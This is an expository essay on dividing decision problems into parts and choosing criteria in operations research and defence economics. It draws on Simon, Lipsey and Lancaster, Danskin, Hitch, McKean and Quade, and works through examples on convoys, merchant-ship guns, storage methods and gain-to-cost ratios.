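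To put numbers on his example, suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and a second room of the same size has two at 30 and 50 degrees. After several hours, the first room will be at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 40. After several days, the whole building will be at about 30. An engineer predicting a cubicle's temperature this afternoon can ignore the other room. To predict its temperature next week, the engineer needs the other room's average temperature but not the temperatures of its individual cubicles.

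Simon stated these two properties generally. In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. The second property resembles Enthoven and Rowen's condition that managers can work separately if each needs to know only the total performance of the other's system. The first means that the right place to divide a problem depends on how long the answer has to last. A firm might safely schedule its trucks for the week without consulting the sales department, but it could not choose a site for a new depot that way.

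Simon thought that departmental boundaries in an organization act much like the walls between rooms, because people mostly deal with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues. He saw the same structure in the economy, where the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others. He made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most industries. An analyst cannot assign a part like this to one subproblem and ignore its links to the others.

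The argument does not show that every problem can be divided well. Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all imaginable systems, but defended his approach by saying that they are common in nature. He also suggested that people may think the world divides neatly because they fail to notice or understand the systems that do not. Still, he believed that the world's actual structure was "at least half the truth", because complex things can evolve faster if they are built from stable smaller parts.

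*Simon on complexity* (2013) also objects that Simon did not consider non-linear causes. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference can lead to a large difference in the outcome, so the effects of connected parts are hard to separate. The building does not have this problem, since the heat flow between two rooms is proportional to the difference in their temperatures, but an organization may. Two departments that share a loading dock will barely affect each other until the dock is full, when one more truck can delay everyone. An analyst who measured their interaction in a quiet month would wrongly conclude that it was safe to treat them separately.

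### When another part cannot be put right

Even a correct test for one part of a problem may give the wrong answer if something is wrong elsewhere. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general theorem about this in 1956, known as the theory of the second best. In economic theory, an economy makes the best use of its resources when it meets a set of conditions, such as that every price equals marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even where it is still possible.

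The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* uses the example of a monopolist who charges more than marginal cost. Some customers will turn to substitutes. If the makers of the substitutes price them at cost, too many customers may switch, and the economy will produce too much of the substitutes and too little of the monopolist's product.

The same thing can happen inside a firm. Suppose it costs the firm 10 to send a load by truck and 12 to send it by rail, but an old accounting rule that nobody can change makes the shipping department pay 14 for a truck. If head office charges the true cost of rail, the department will use rail, and the firm will spend 12 instead of 10. Head office can correct this by charging 15 for rail, which would be the wrong price if trucks were priced correctly. But both methods would then cost the department more than they cost the firm, so it might not send some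 loads that were worth sending. The best price for rail depends on how many such loads there are.

According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the theorem seems to have shocked economists. They had generally thought it desirable to satisfy the conditions wherever they could, one industry at a time, whether or not the conditions held elsewhere. Many managers follow the same policy when they try to make each department efficient in turn.

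The theorem is less damaging if the parts are separable. The encyclopedia entry goes too far in saying that a second-best solution requires departing from all the other conditions. Suppose the firm with 100 truck-days has a third department that holds 20 of them under an agreement nobody can reopen. As long as its trucks do not affect the other two departments, those two should still divide the remaining 80 so that one more truck-day is worth the same to each, which gives them 28.8 and 51.2. The firm loses something because of the mistake in the third department, but the rule for the other two stays the same. The case of truck and rail prices was different because the shipping department could substitute one for the other.

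Economists continued to disagree about how much piecemeal policy can achieve. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the best nor the second-best outcome is achievable, the best policy under quite general circumstances is to meet the conditions for the best outcome one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputed this, arguing that the effect of any one change on welfare depends on its specific context. An analyst who knows that another part of the organization is badly run therefore has to ask whether people can respond by shifting between that part and the one under study.

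### Opponents

An opponent can connect parts of a problem that do not otherwise affect each other. Suppose an attacker can strike one of three sites, with expected losses to the defender of 40, 38 and 10, and will choose the site where the loss is largest. An analyst who studies only the first site finds a way to cut its loss to 10 and reports a gain of 30. But the attacker will now strike the second site, where the loss is 38, so the measure reduces the defender's expected loss by only 2.

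A second analyst might find a way to cut the loss at the second site to 10. If the first site is still unprotected, this measure is worth nothing, because the attacker would strike the first site anyway. But the two measures together reduce the loss from 40 to 10, a gain of 30, although their separate values add up to only 2. The defender might also do better than the original measure by splitting its 30 points of reduction between the sites. Reducing the first loss by 16 and the second by 14 leaves both at 24, a gain of 16.

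If the threat were a storm, equally likely to hit any of the three sites, the first measure would save 30 whenever the storm hit the first site, or 10 on average, whatever the defender did elsewhere. The problem would be separable because the storm's chance of hitting a site would not depend on how well that site was protected.

Enthoven and Rowen described how an opponent's response to an improvement in one area can affect others. If the United States improved its radars until the Soviet Union could no longer jam them, Soviet planners might add decoys, arm their bombers with missiles that could be launched from a distance, shelter the bombers on the ground so that more survived, build missiles instead of bombers, or even improve their civil defence. Each of these would reduce American capability in some other area that the radar engineers might never have considered.

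In *On Suboptimization*, Danskin (1966), of the Center for Naval Analyses, tested mathematically whether an analyst can solve such problems piece by piece. In the method he examined, the analyst sorts the systems into groups, assumes how much each side will put into each group, and finds the best choices within each group. The analyst then repeats the calculation for every possible division between the groups and picks the best division. Danskin first showed that this works when there is no opponent, as with the two departments and their trucks. It also works for a game in which each side has a strategy that is the best reply to the other's.

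Dividing a problem can fail when the problem is a max-min problem, in which one side commits its resources first to get the highest return it can, and the other side sees that choice and tries to make the return as low as possible. Danskin proved this with an example containing three systems. In the solution to the whole problem, the first side puts 46.5 per cent of its resources into the first system, nothing into the second and 53.5 per cent into the third. The opponent puts 61.5 per cent of its effort against the first system and 38.5 per cent against the third.

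He then took the first two systems by themselves and gave each side the same resources it had used on them in the full solution. The best choice for the first side now put about 3 per cent of its total resources into the second system, which had received nothing before. An analyst who solved those two systems together and added the third afterwards would not find the right answer.

The separate calculation holds the opponent's effort against the first two systems fixed at 61.5 per cent. In the full problem, an opponent who saw the first side move resources into the second system could shift effort to or from the third. Similarly, the analyst of the first of the three sites assumes that the attacker will stay there.

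Danskin's counterexample disproves the general rule, but it does not show how often piecewise analysis goes wrong or how large the resulting errors are. The misplaced share in his example is small. He concluded that whenever there is conflict, an analyst cannot be sure of solving the whole problem by taking the parts one at a time. His result for games suggests a narrower warning, because the method worked there despite the conflict. The method can fail when one side sees the other's choice before making its own. Defenders often have to choose first, since they must build fences, radars or the safeguards on an AI system before anyone attacks them.

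### Choosing the cut

Enthoven and Rowen thought that an analyst has to start somewhere in the middle of a problem and work up and down from there. They considered finding useful subproblems the most fruitful and most difficult part of a defence study, and thought much of the later computation was trivial. They also believed that analysts could find large improvements without ever dividing the whole defence establishment correctly.

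1. Group activities by the result they produce together, even if they look nothing alike. A bomber, its crew and its shelter belong in one part, and an interceptor belongs in another.
2. Take each pair of parts and imagine a realistic change in one of them. Check whether it would change the best *choice* in the other, and not only how well the other does. A rise in the price of fuel may hurt two departments without giving either a reason to copy or consult the other.
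3. If the choice would change, find out why. A budget can usually deal with an effect that depends only on how much the other part uses or achieves. If the effect depends on how the other part does its work, combine the two parts, or let whoever is responsible for the whole help to design the one that causes it.
4. Give each part a budget or a price for the resources they compete for. Buy shared goods, such as warning, centrally.
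5. List anything outside the part that is known to be wrong and cannot be changed, such as the accounting rule for trucks, and check whether people can shift between it and the part under study.
6. If there is an opponent, put the proposed choices for all the parts together and let someone playing the opponent respond to the whole set.
7. Repeat the analysis with a different cut. If the recommendation changes, the two cuts have left out different interactions, and the analyst should study those before recommending anything.

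## Choosing the criterion

After dividing a problem, an analyst needs a test for ranking the options in each part. McKean thought the right test for a firm, a government or an individual was which option had the largest gains minus costs. He added that this does not tell an analyst much, because someone still has to decide what to count as a gain or a cost and how to measure it.

### Gains minus costs

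A firm can sometimes apply the test directly because it measures both gains and costs in dollars. Military planners usually cannot, because nobody has an accepted way to subtract money and lost aircraft from the damage done to an enemy, as Hitch and McKean wrote in a passage that Watts quotes.

Suppose one bombing force would destroy 100 targets for $10 billion, and a larger one would destroy 130 for $16 billion. The larger force destroys 30 more targets for another $6 billion, so it is better if destroying each extra target is worth more than $200 million to the nation. No market sets a price for destroyed targets. If the larger force would also lose more aircrews, the planner needs a price for their lives too.

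In 1956 Hitch guessed that researchers made more mistakes by avoiding money where it was a suitable measure than by using it where it was not. Many of these researchers were scientists or engineers who preferred physical measures, such as man-hours or tons of steel, even when they did not suit the problem. He suspected that the American economy was more efficient than the American military partly because people in the economy measure both effort and results in money. But he thought money costs were irrelevant to many military problems, such as how to arrange warships around a convoy.

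The common unit need not be money. During the Second World War the Allies hung nets from booms on about 600 merchant ships to stop torpedoes. The nets covered only part of the hull and worked badly against one type of German torpedo, but in theory they would still stop about 44 per cent of torpedoes. After submarines had torpedoed 25 of these ships, analysts worked out that the nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes were worth. The analysts could subtract the cost from the savings, and they recommended fitting no more nets.

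### Fixing the objective or the budget

When gains and costs have no common unit, an analyst can hold one constant and compare the options by the other. The analyst then looks for either the cheapest way to reach a fixed objective or the option that achieves the most within a fixed budget.

McKean used the storage of petroleum products to show how hard it can be to define an objective. An oil company might look for the cheapest storage method that keeps its products in a specified condition. But it could define that condition by the gum content after two months or after six, and it could also set limits on sediment, colour or ash. McKean thought a petroleum expert could list a dozen or more such variables. He gave no figures, so the ones in this table are invented.

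| Storage method | Cost per barrel (cents) | Gum after two months (mg per 100 ml) | Gum after six months (mg per 100 ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 7 |

If the company wants no more than 3 milligrams of gum after two months, A is the cheapest method. If it wants no more than 6 milligrams after six months, it should choose B, and if it wants no more than 4 milligrams after six months, it has to pay for C. Each calculation is correct, but whoever sets the standard in effect chooses the method. McKean advised setting the standard by asking how storage affects the firm's sales and eventually its profits. For example, a company that sells nearly everything within two months has little reason to care how much gum there is after six months.

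Suppose the company fixes the budget at 12 cents and wants the least gum after six months. It would choose method B, just as it would if it fixed the standard at 6 milligrams and minimized the cost. The two forms agree whenever the fixed figures match in this way, so the analyst should fix whichever figure someone has a good reason for. An office that receives its budget from above can reasonably take it as given. A hospital has a better reason to fix the objective, because running out of blood is much worse than spending a little too much.

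*Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives* (Quade, 1981) describes how analysts for a blood programme in Greater New York kept the availability of blood at its existing high level and looked for ways to reduce waste and deliveries. In the first test, the share of blood that went out of date fell from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, and the average number of deliveries to a hospital blood bank fell from 7.8 a week to 4.2. The programme allowed hospitals to postpone elective operations when supplies ran short. If the analysts had insisted that blood be available for every purpose at all times, their results would have been very different.

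A fixed objective can be expensive because the person who sets it may never see its cost. Quade cites a weapons study, described by Hitch and McKean, in which a limit on casualties led to solutions costing $100 million, at the margin, to save one life. The same resources could have saved many more lives. An analyst can expose such a mistake by reporting the cost of several levels of the objective. A fixed budget needs the same check because the sum may be wrong, as it was in Paxson's study.

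Once the objective is fixed, the analyst must also decide how to treat extra benefits. McKean proposed estimating their value and deducting it from the cost. Suppose that delivering parts within 48 hours would cost $100,000 a year by truck and $95,000 by air. If advertisements painted on the trucks were worth $10,000, the net cost of the trucks would be $90,000, and they would be the better choice.

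### Reporting several outcomes

An analyst who cannot settle on one objective can describe what each option would do and let the client choose. McKean called this "consumers' research", after the magazines and laboratories that test products for shoppers. They can report how two television sets differ without telling the buyer which to prefer. McKean thought this was better than finding the cheapest way to reach an arbitrary objective, which would only appear to give a definite answer.

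In the table of storage methods, for example, an analyst can rule out D without knowing how the company weighs gum against money, because B costs less and leaves less gum at both dates. The company still has to choose among A, B and C.

RAND analysts used this approach to study how to protect the Oosterschelde estuary in the Netherlands from storm floods. Almost everyone agreed that the area needed protection, but they disagreed on how much, and people had many other concerns, down to the microscopic organisms in the water. Quade reports that the analysts measured these concerns separately and displayed all the results so that the parties could make their own judgements. He thought the study showed that analysts do not need to combine unlike measures into one. This approach suits a decision in which several groups have a say and want different things, but it works less well for a busy official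 with forty similar decisions to make.

### Guns on merchant ships

An analyst can choose a sensible form of criterion and still measure the wrong thing. Early in the Second World War, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Anti-aircraft guns were the obvious remedy, but they were expensive, other forces needed them, and there was little time to train gunners. After nearly a year of argument about whether to install them, analysts examined the records and found that gunners had shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks.

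By that test the guns looked useless. The analysts then reconsidered the guns' purpose, which was to protect the ship. Gunfire that spoils a pilot's aim does this even if the aircraft gets home. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history site, ships that fired at level bombers had a 10 per cent chance of sinking, compared with 25 per cent for ships that did not. The results for dive-bombing were similar. In a hundred attacks, the guns would have brought down about four aircraft and saved about 15 ships. Merchant ships kept their guns for the rest of the war.

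The comparison was not an experiment, and surprise may account for part of the difference of 15 ships. Some ships may have held their fire because they saw the aircraft too late, and a surprised ship is easier to hit whether or not it has guns. The figures show that the number of aircraft shot down was a very poor measure of what the guns were doing for the ships, but they don't show that the guns did more good on ships than they would have done at a port or with an army.

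Quade quotes Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND analyst who led the air base study, on a similar problem in policing speeding drivers. Police can ambush them or patrol in plain sight. An ambush probably punishes more drivers and collects more in fines. A visible patrol catches fewer speeders but may prevent more accidents, because drivers slow down when they see it. If a city judges its police by arrests, it will favour the ambush.

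Quade considered a proxy good if achieving it closely reflects achieving the real objective. Analysts who helped the fire service in Wilmington, Delaware, could not calculate how the location of fire stations would affect deaths and property losses, so they used travel times, which they could measure and which were plausibly linked to both. Quade thought spending per pupil was a much worse proxy for judging schools, because it measures what goes into a school and may be a poor guide to what the pupils learn.

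### The size of convoys

Allied navies also had to decide how many merchant ships should sail together. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy study of the submarine war, gives figures for 114 transatlantic convoys between July 1942 and March 1943. In the western North Atlantic, submarines sank about one ship per convoy, not counting stragglers, whether the convoy had 10 to 29 ships or 50 to 69. The number of escorts was also nearly the same, between six and seven.

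Judged by losses per convoy, size made no difference. But the Allies had a given number of ships to get across the ocean and could choose how many convoys to divide them into. At these rates, sixty ships sailing as three convoys of twenty would lose nearly three ships, while sixty sailing together would lose one, so each ship ran about a third of the risk in the larger convoy.

The Navy's analysts had an explanation for this. A torpedo fired from the side could cross only three or four columns of ships, so extra columns gave the submarine no more targets within range. A large convoy was also not much easier to find. The analysts estimated that the distance at which a submarine could detect a convoy grew roughly with the cube root of the number of ships, so it could detect a convoy of 64 ships about four times as far away as a single ship. If the 64 ships sailed separately, submarines would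 have 64 things to find instead of one, so grouping them would reduce the number of contacts by a factor of 16. The analysts acknowledged that losses had been too low to make their studies of convoy size statistically certain.

Safety per ship was still only a proxy, because the purpose of the ships was to deliver cargo. Large convoys crowd the ports, and ships wait longer for the next convoy to leave. The Navy's analysts considered a ship that spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port. If larger convoys raised its time in port to 20 days, each round trip would take 30 days instead of 25. The analysts counted this as a 20 per cent loss of cargo, but a trip that is 20 per cent longer reduces the cargo delivered per month by about 17 per cent. Either way, the larger convoys would have to save a great many ships to make up for the lost cargo.

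They made a similar calculation to decide whether ships should sail in convoys at all. Using data on American coastal trade in June 1943, they estimated that ships in convoys carried only 69 per cent of the cargo that the same ships could carry alone. They assumed that, for each month at sea, submarines would sink 4 per cent of convoyed ships and 20 per cent of ships sailing alone. Ships sailing alone would deliver more cargo at first, but after about three months so many would have sunk that the convoyed ships would deliver more each month. The convoyed ships would take six or seven months to catch up in total cargo delivered, so on these assumptions convoys were the right choice only if the war would last longer than that.

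In 1956 Hitch examined a related case, the mathematician Bernard Koopman's suggestion that warships screening a convoy be judged by their probability of keeping submarines out. Hitch pointed out that a navy could probably do best by that test if it kept all its ships in harbour. If the analyst ruled that out, the answer would appear to be an extremely dense screen around each convoy. The navy would then have enough warships for only a few convoys, and too little cargo might cross the Atlantic. Hitch wanted a criterion that took account of the flow of shipping, since that was the reason for having the warships. He also warned researchers to beware of any criterion that they had to keep constraining to avoid absurd results.

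### Whether a rule could make the choice

In these cases the analysts improved the criterion by thinking about what an operation was for. Alchian, Hitch and other RAND economists argued in their 1951 paper on the best system that no rule could replace such thinking, and that there was "no escape from the need for judgment" in selecting objectives. Watts reports their reason: the political goals for which a nation prepares for war are usually categorical and not suited to numerical analysis. Defending an ally, for example, is hard to express as a quantity that a larger bomber force would increase by 12 per cent.

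In 1960 Hitch and McKean gave a more practical reason. They held that no criterion suits every problem, because the right one depends on which alternatives are open, what the decision-maker must take as given, and what anyone can measure. In the merchant ship example, a captain whose ship already has a gun needs to know only whether firing it makes the ship safer. An official with too few guns has to compare the ships with ports and airfields, and needs a measure that covers all of them.

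James Schlesinger, another RAND economist, wrote in 1967 that nobody had devised adequate measures of merit for most "higher-order" problems, meaning broad questions of strategy. He said the measures might improve, but expected a substantial part of any of them to remain subjective.

Watts goes further and suggests that there is no general *method* for choosing criteria. He acknowledges that he may not be able to prove this mathematically, so he supports it with cases that analysts and historians judged by very different criteria, including the battle against the submarines, the bombing of Germany and RAND's bomber study. He did not select the cases at random, but he argues that this does not matter because a few cases with different criteria are enough to refute a universal solution.

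The cases refute a universal criterion, but they are weaker evidence against a universal method, because the same method can give different answers in different circumstances. Gains minus costs is a fairly general method, but analysts usually lack the set of values needed to apply it.

When a decision belongs to a group, those values may not exist in any usable form. Suppose three managers have to choose a storage method from the table. The production manager ranks the methods A, B, C, the sales manager ranks them B, C, A, and the chief chemist ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so voting on pairs does not produce a best method. Quade cites Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that, under a few reasonable assumptions, no general procedure can turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. The theorem applies to procedures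 that use only rankings, but a manager who could show that gum was costing the firm a great deal of money might persuade the other two.

### How much better measurement can do

Hitch accepted that researchers did not know how to choose the best criterion, but thought they often knew enough to tell a good one from a very bad one. In 1956 he criticized operations researchers for filling their journals with mathematical techniques and avoiding the subject of criteria because it involved value judgements and so did not seem scientific. Yet he found it hard to think of studies whose conclusions were not extremely sensitive to the criterion. He expected the first theories of criteria to be bad, as early theories in other sciences had been.

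Measurement can reduce the judgement a decision needs, even when it does not supply the criterion. Suppose that, in the storage example, every milligram of gum after six months lowers the price of a barrel by an amount that nobody knows exactly. Method B is better than A if that amount is more than a third of a cent, and better than C if it is less than one and a half cents. If the managers all think the amount is between half a cent and a cent, they should choose B, even if they disagree on the exact figure. If their estimates run from a tenth of a cent to three cents, the estimates favour different methods, so the analyst knows that this amount is worth more research.

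Watts also considers whether the theory of measurement could help. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished scales by what their numbers mean. Some scales, such as the mineral hardness scale, only put things in order. On others, such as the Fahrenheit scale, differences have a meaning but ratios do not, so a day at 60 degrees is not twice as warm as one at 30. On scales of length and weight, ratios have a meaning too. Watts concludes that this theory is little help in choosing criteria, because a criterion is about the overall value of an outcome, not a physical quantity.

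The theory can still exclude some criteria. If planners can only rank military results, the size of the difference between two results has no meaning, so they cannot subtract costs from results. But they can fix the budget and choose the option whose result ranks highest.

How much measurement can help depends on what people disagree about. Everyone who argued about the merchant ships' guns wanted the ships to survive, so better data could settle the argument. In the Oosterschelde case, better data could show how each flood barrier would affect the estuary's wildlife, but could not determine how much weight the Dutch should give those effects.

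### Revising the objective

Analysts often discover partway through a study that they have the wrong objective. Quade thought this was normal and even welcome. Decision-makers seldom start with carefully worked-out objectives, and may not know what they want until they learn what they can get. An analyst begins with a tentative objective, works out what it would lead to, and shows the results to the client, who may then change the objective. Quade considered finding the right objective more important than finding the best option, because a study with the wrong objective solves the wrong problem.

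He gave the example of an official who asks where to put a new medical centre. The official's real aim is probably to improve health in the district. Several small neighbourhood clinics, or a programme to screen apparently healthy people for heart disease and cancer, might do more for the same money. Neither option will appear in a study that compares sites for one large building.

Hitch explained the reasoning behind this in his 1960 paper on choosing objectives. If ends and means differ only in level, an analyst can examine an objective like any other means, by asking what it contributes at the next level up and whether something else would contribute more. Hitch thought analysts often could not do anything useful at a low level unless they also contributed at a high one. He also told them to give up the false hope that some authority would give them the answer.

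The air base study began when the Air Force asked RAND for the best locations for overseas bomber bases, considering such things as terrain and climate. According to Watts, Wohlstetter found the request so tedious that he nearly declined it. Then he realized that the bases would become more vulnerable as Soviet forces improved. A good location for flying was of little use if an enemy could destroy the bombers on the ground. His team therefore studied how to deter an attack, and compared whole systems of bases by cost, distance from the targets and chances of surviving. Their work also saved the Air Force a billion dollars in planned construction.

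An analyst who keeps asking what an objective is for will eventually reach national security or human welfare, which nobody can calculate. Each step up makes the criterion more relevant but harder to apply. Losses per convoy came straight from the records, but estimating total cargo delivered required a guess about how long the war would last. The analyst can reasonably stop at the highest level where they can still estimate how the options differ. Hitch wrote in 1956 that, fortunately, a researcher can recognize the general features of the larger problem without having to solve it.

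Revising the objective can also cause political trouble. Quade noted that people often find it easier to agree on a programme than on a goal, because they can support the same programme for different reasons. One council member may want a health centre for the care it provides and another for the jobs. If an analyst makes them agree on a single objective first, they may fail to agree and the centre may not be built.

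### Who should choose

McKean thought the client should describe the general objectives, but the researcher usually must, and should, select the criterion. The best argument for this is that connecting a measure with an objective takes technical knowledge. A shipping official might well have accepted aircraft shot down as the test of a gun, or losses per convoy as the test of convoy size. It took people who had studied the attacks to see what was wrong with these measures.

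Hitch said that no self-respecting scientist would let a client define the problem in the scientist's own field, and he used Koopman's term "authorititis" for the habit of letting the client choose the criterion. He thought it even worse to give the client a separate answer for every plausible criterion, because the client understood the implications of the criteria even less than the researcher did and now had conflicting answers as well.

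Hitch also thought that a good analyst could sometimes make the choice easier. Warships escorting a convoy, for example, must protect it and hunt submarines, and the best formation for one purpose may be poor for the other. An analyst could list the best compromises and let an admiral pick one, but Hitch preferred to look for a common measure of both results, or for a formation that did nearly as well as possible at both. The search might lead the analyst to invent a new formation.

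The best argument for letting the client choose is that some of these choices are value judgements rather than technical ones. Quade quotes Harry Hatry, who objected in 1970 to analysts combining several kinds of effectiveness into a single number. An analyst who does this has to decide how much each kind matters, and Hatry thought many of those judgements belonged in the political process. He complained that analysts buried them in their procedures, where decision-makers seldom saw or understood them, and he wanted analysts to display the main trade-offs instead. Decision-makers could set the weights themselves, but Quade warned that the analyst guiding them would still have a powerful influence.

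McKean and Hatry were mostly concerned with different decisions. The analyst should choose the measure for finding out whether gunfire protects a ship, because that is a question about causes. Someone accountable to the public should decide how many sailors' lives to risk for a shipload of grain. Many choices fall between these, because the same thing can be a means to one person and an end to another. The analyst can at least tell the client which value judgements the criterion contains and how far the recommendation depends on them.

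An analyst who only lists outcomes still makes part of the choice for the client. McKean observed that a product tester has to decide which characteristics the consumer cares about. The invented table of storage methods has no column for colour, so a manager who relied on it might not think to ask about colour.

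## Checking a criterion for common errors

Analysts have no rule for picking the right criterion, but they can check for mistakes that others have made. Hitch agreed with Koopman that the most common fallacies in operations research occur in choosing how to measure gains and effort. McKean discussed common errors and ways to guard against them in his 1957 paper on government spending. Hitch and McKean listed such errors in their 1960 book, and McKean discussed them again in a chapter of *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964), a volume of RAND lectures meant mainly for the people who had to use such analyses.

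### The most gain at the least cost

Usually no single plan does the most good at the least cost, though people often ask for one. The cheapest plan of all is to do nothing. In the table of storage methods, A cost the least and C left the least gum, so no method would satisfy a manager who insisted on both. The request makes sense only if one option is at least as good as every other in both respects, in which case the choice is easy.

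This error is easy to spot because the instructions contain two superlatives, such as "best service" and "lowest price". The analyst can correct it by fixing either the gain or the cost, or by expressing both in a common unit and subtracting the cost from the gain. But an analyst who wants a single number and has no common unit will often divide the gain by the cost instead.

### Ratios

McKean compared a system that would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion with one that would destroy 200 targets for $50 billion. An analyst who ranks them by targets destroyed per dollar will choose the small system, which destroys 10 targets per billion dollars, compared with 4 for the large one. But the ability to destroy 10 targets may do almost nothing to deter a powerful enemy.

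The choice between the two systems depends on whether the other 190 targets are worth another $49 billion, or about $258 million each. If each target is worth more than that to the nation, the large system is better. If each is worth between $100 million and $258 million, the small one is better. If each is worth less than $100 million, neither system is worth buying, although the small one still has the higher ratio.

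To see how misleading a ratio can be as a criterion, suppose a system that costs c produces a gain of 10√c, with gain and cost measured in the same units.

| Cost | Gain | Gain divided by cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| 25 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 36 | 60 | 1.7 | 24 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The ratio of gain to cost is 10/√c, which falls as the cost c rises, so the smallest system always has the highest ratio. A system costing 0.01 would have a ratio of 100 but a gain of only 1. Gain minus cost keeps rising until one more unit of spending adds only one unit of gain. Each additional unit adds 5/√c, so this happens when c is 25.

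Most real systems have a start-up cost, which makes the error harder to see. Suppose the buyer must first spend 4 on a headquarters, and only the spending beyond that produces the gain. The ratio is now highest when the buyer spends another 4, for a total cost of 8 and a gain of 20. Gain minus cost is then only 12, even though the system looks sensible and moderate in size. If the buyer spent 25 beyond the headquarters, the total cost would be 29, the gain 50 and the difference 21.

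A ratio of gain to cost is harmless once the budget or the objective is fixed. If every option costs 25, dividing each gain by 25 leaves the options in the same order. If every option produces a gain of 50, the cheapest has the highest ratio. This is why the first of the three ratios in RAND's 1950 bombing study was sounder than the others.

A ratio also works if the buyer can repeat the small option with the same result each time. Fifty of McKean's small systems would cost $50 billion and destroy 500 targets, but only if the last one could find ten targets as easily as the first.

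Even with a fixed total budget, choosing projects by their ratio of gain to cost can fail if the projects differ in size. Suppose an office has 10 to spend. One project costs 6 and gains 12, and two others cost 5 and gain 9 each. An official who starts with the highest ratio will buy the first project, have too little left for either of the others, and gain 12. Buying the other two instead would gain 18.

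A ratio can also depend on bookkeeping. *Criteria for the Selection of Water-Resource Projects* (McKean, 1955) discusses the estimates of cost and gain that officials use to choose among irrigation and flood-control projects. Suppose a dam costs 10 to build, brings benefits of 30 and floods farmland worth 5. An official who counts the farmland as a cost gets a ratio of 2, while one who subtracts it from the benefits gets 2.5, even though the net gain is 15 in both cases.

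Economists still propose new ratios, such as the marginal value of public funds, which divides what a programme is worth to the people it helps by its net cost to the government. *Three Criteria for Evaluating Social Programs* points out that this test takes the total budget as given and ignores the social cost of raising the money. The ratio may help officials compare programmes within a budget, but they cannot use it to decide how large the budget should be.

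When a criterion is a ratio, the analyst should check whether the denominator can differ between options. If it can, the analyst should report gains and costs separately and work out how much each increase in size would add to both.

### The wrong size of objective or budget

Fixing the budget or the objective avoids the problem with ratios, but the level chosen may be wrong. If the budget in the formula is 100, an analyst can correctly find the system with the largest gain for that sum, but the gain will only just cover the cost.

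McKean (1961), in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, quoted a Senate subcommittee that saw two ways to plan defence spending. Officials could decide what the country needed and then look for the money, or set a spending limit and refuse any needs that did not fit within it. McKean rejected both, arguing that the right budget depends on what it buys and that whether a need is worth meeting depends on its cost.

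The usual sign of this error is that people defend a figure as "what we need" or "what we can afford", but cannot say what a little more or a little less would bring. McKean's remedy was to ask whether the last addition to each programme is worth its cost, and whether a further addition would be. The encyclopedia article *Economics of Defense* explains that a list of priorities does not show how much to spend on each item, and that planners should make any shift of money that yields more than it costs.

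Officials can do this only if they have some idea of what each sum buys. McKean noted that the Air Force's proposed budget for 1958 included $3.84 billion for "military personnel". These people worked on every kind of mission, so nobody could judge from the figure whether the country needed more of them. "National security" would be too broad a heading, because nobody knows what one more unit of it would be. McKean suggested headings in between, such as the nuclear striking force, whose output officials could at least judge for themselves.

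### Wrong costs and neglected spillovers

McKean told anyone who suboptimizes to watch three things:

1. what the resources would be worth in other departments;
2. how the operation affects the costs and gains of other operations;
3. whether the criterion, including its measures of gain and cost, is consistent with the aims of the whole firm or government.

His example of idle trucks shows how an analyst can get the cost of a resource wrong. Suppose the firm paid $20,000 for the trucks and could now sell them for $6,000. Another department would save $9,000 on truck hire if it had the idle trucks. The delivery department would spend $5,000 to run the trucks, or $12,000 to send the same parts by rail.

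| What the analyst charges for the trucks | Cost of delivering by truck | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| The price paid, $20,000 | $25,000 | Rail |
| Nothing, because the firm owns them | $5,000 | Truck |
| The resale value, $6,000 | $11,000 | Truck |
| The value to the other department, $9,000 | $14,000 | Rail |

The last row gives the opportunity cost, so the firm should use rail and hand the trucks over to the other department. Charging the price paid happens to lead to the same choice here. But if the other department had no use for the trucks, their opportunity cost would be $6,000, and an analyst who charged $20,000 would waste $1,000 by choosing rail.

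McKean thought private firms seldom made large errors of this kind, because markets put a price on most of what they own. He worried more about government, especially military operations. An analyst should be suspicious of any cost taken from an old invoice and any resource the accounts list as free. To correct the figure, the analyst should ask what would happen to the resource if the plan did not use it.

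The same question applies to shared costs. McKean (1961) wrote that one always wants to know a programme's incremental cost, meaning what it adds to the total. Suppose two programmes share a submarine base that costs 10 a year, and the accountants charge each of them 5. If the government cancels one programme but still needs the whole base for the other, it saves nothing on the base.

If a department's figures improve but the firm's do not, the criterion may have left out a spillover. The analyst can look for spillovers in advance by asking each of the other departments what it would have to do differently. McKean's fleet of trucks, for example, might lower production costs by giving the firm more freedom in choosing sites for new plants, but the delivery department's accounts would not show this gain.

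Spillovers can also reach beyond the firm. McKean mentioned a training programme for machinists, which may benefit society more than it benefits the firm that pays for it. A government that compared such programmes by the firms' profits would undervalue them.

A change in one department's accounts is not always a gain or loss to the firm. Suppose the delivery department uses the firm's own garage less and pays it $10,000 less. If the garage saves only $3,000 in fuel, parts and labour, and has no other work for its mechanics, the firm saves $3,000.

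Asking other departments will not reveal an effect that nobody has yet thought to measure. Kahn and Wiener, in *Ways To Go Wrong*, put narrow criteria first among ten pitfalls that lead to bad results in society. They blamed these criteria partly on parochial and self-interested decision-makers, but also on decision-makers who were not used to considering criteria that were becoming relevant.

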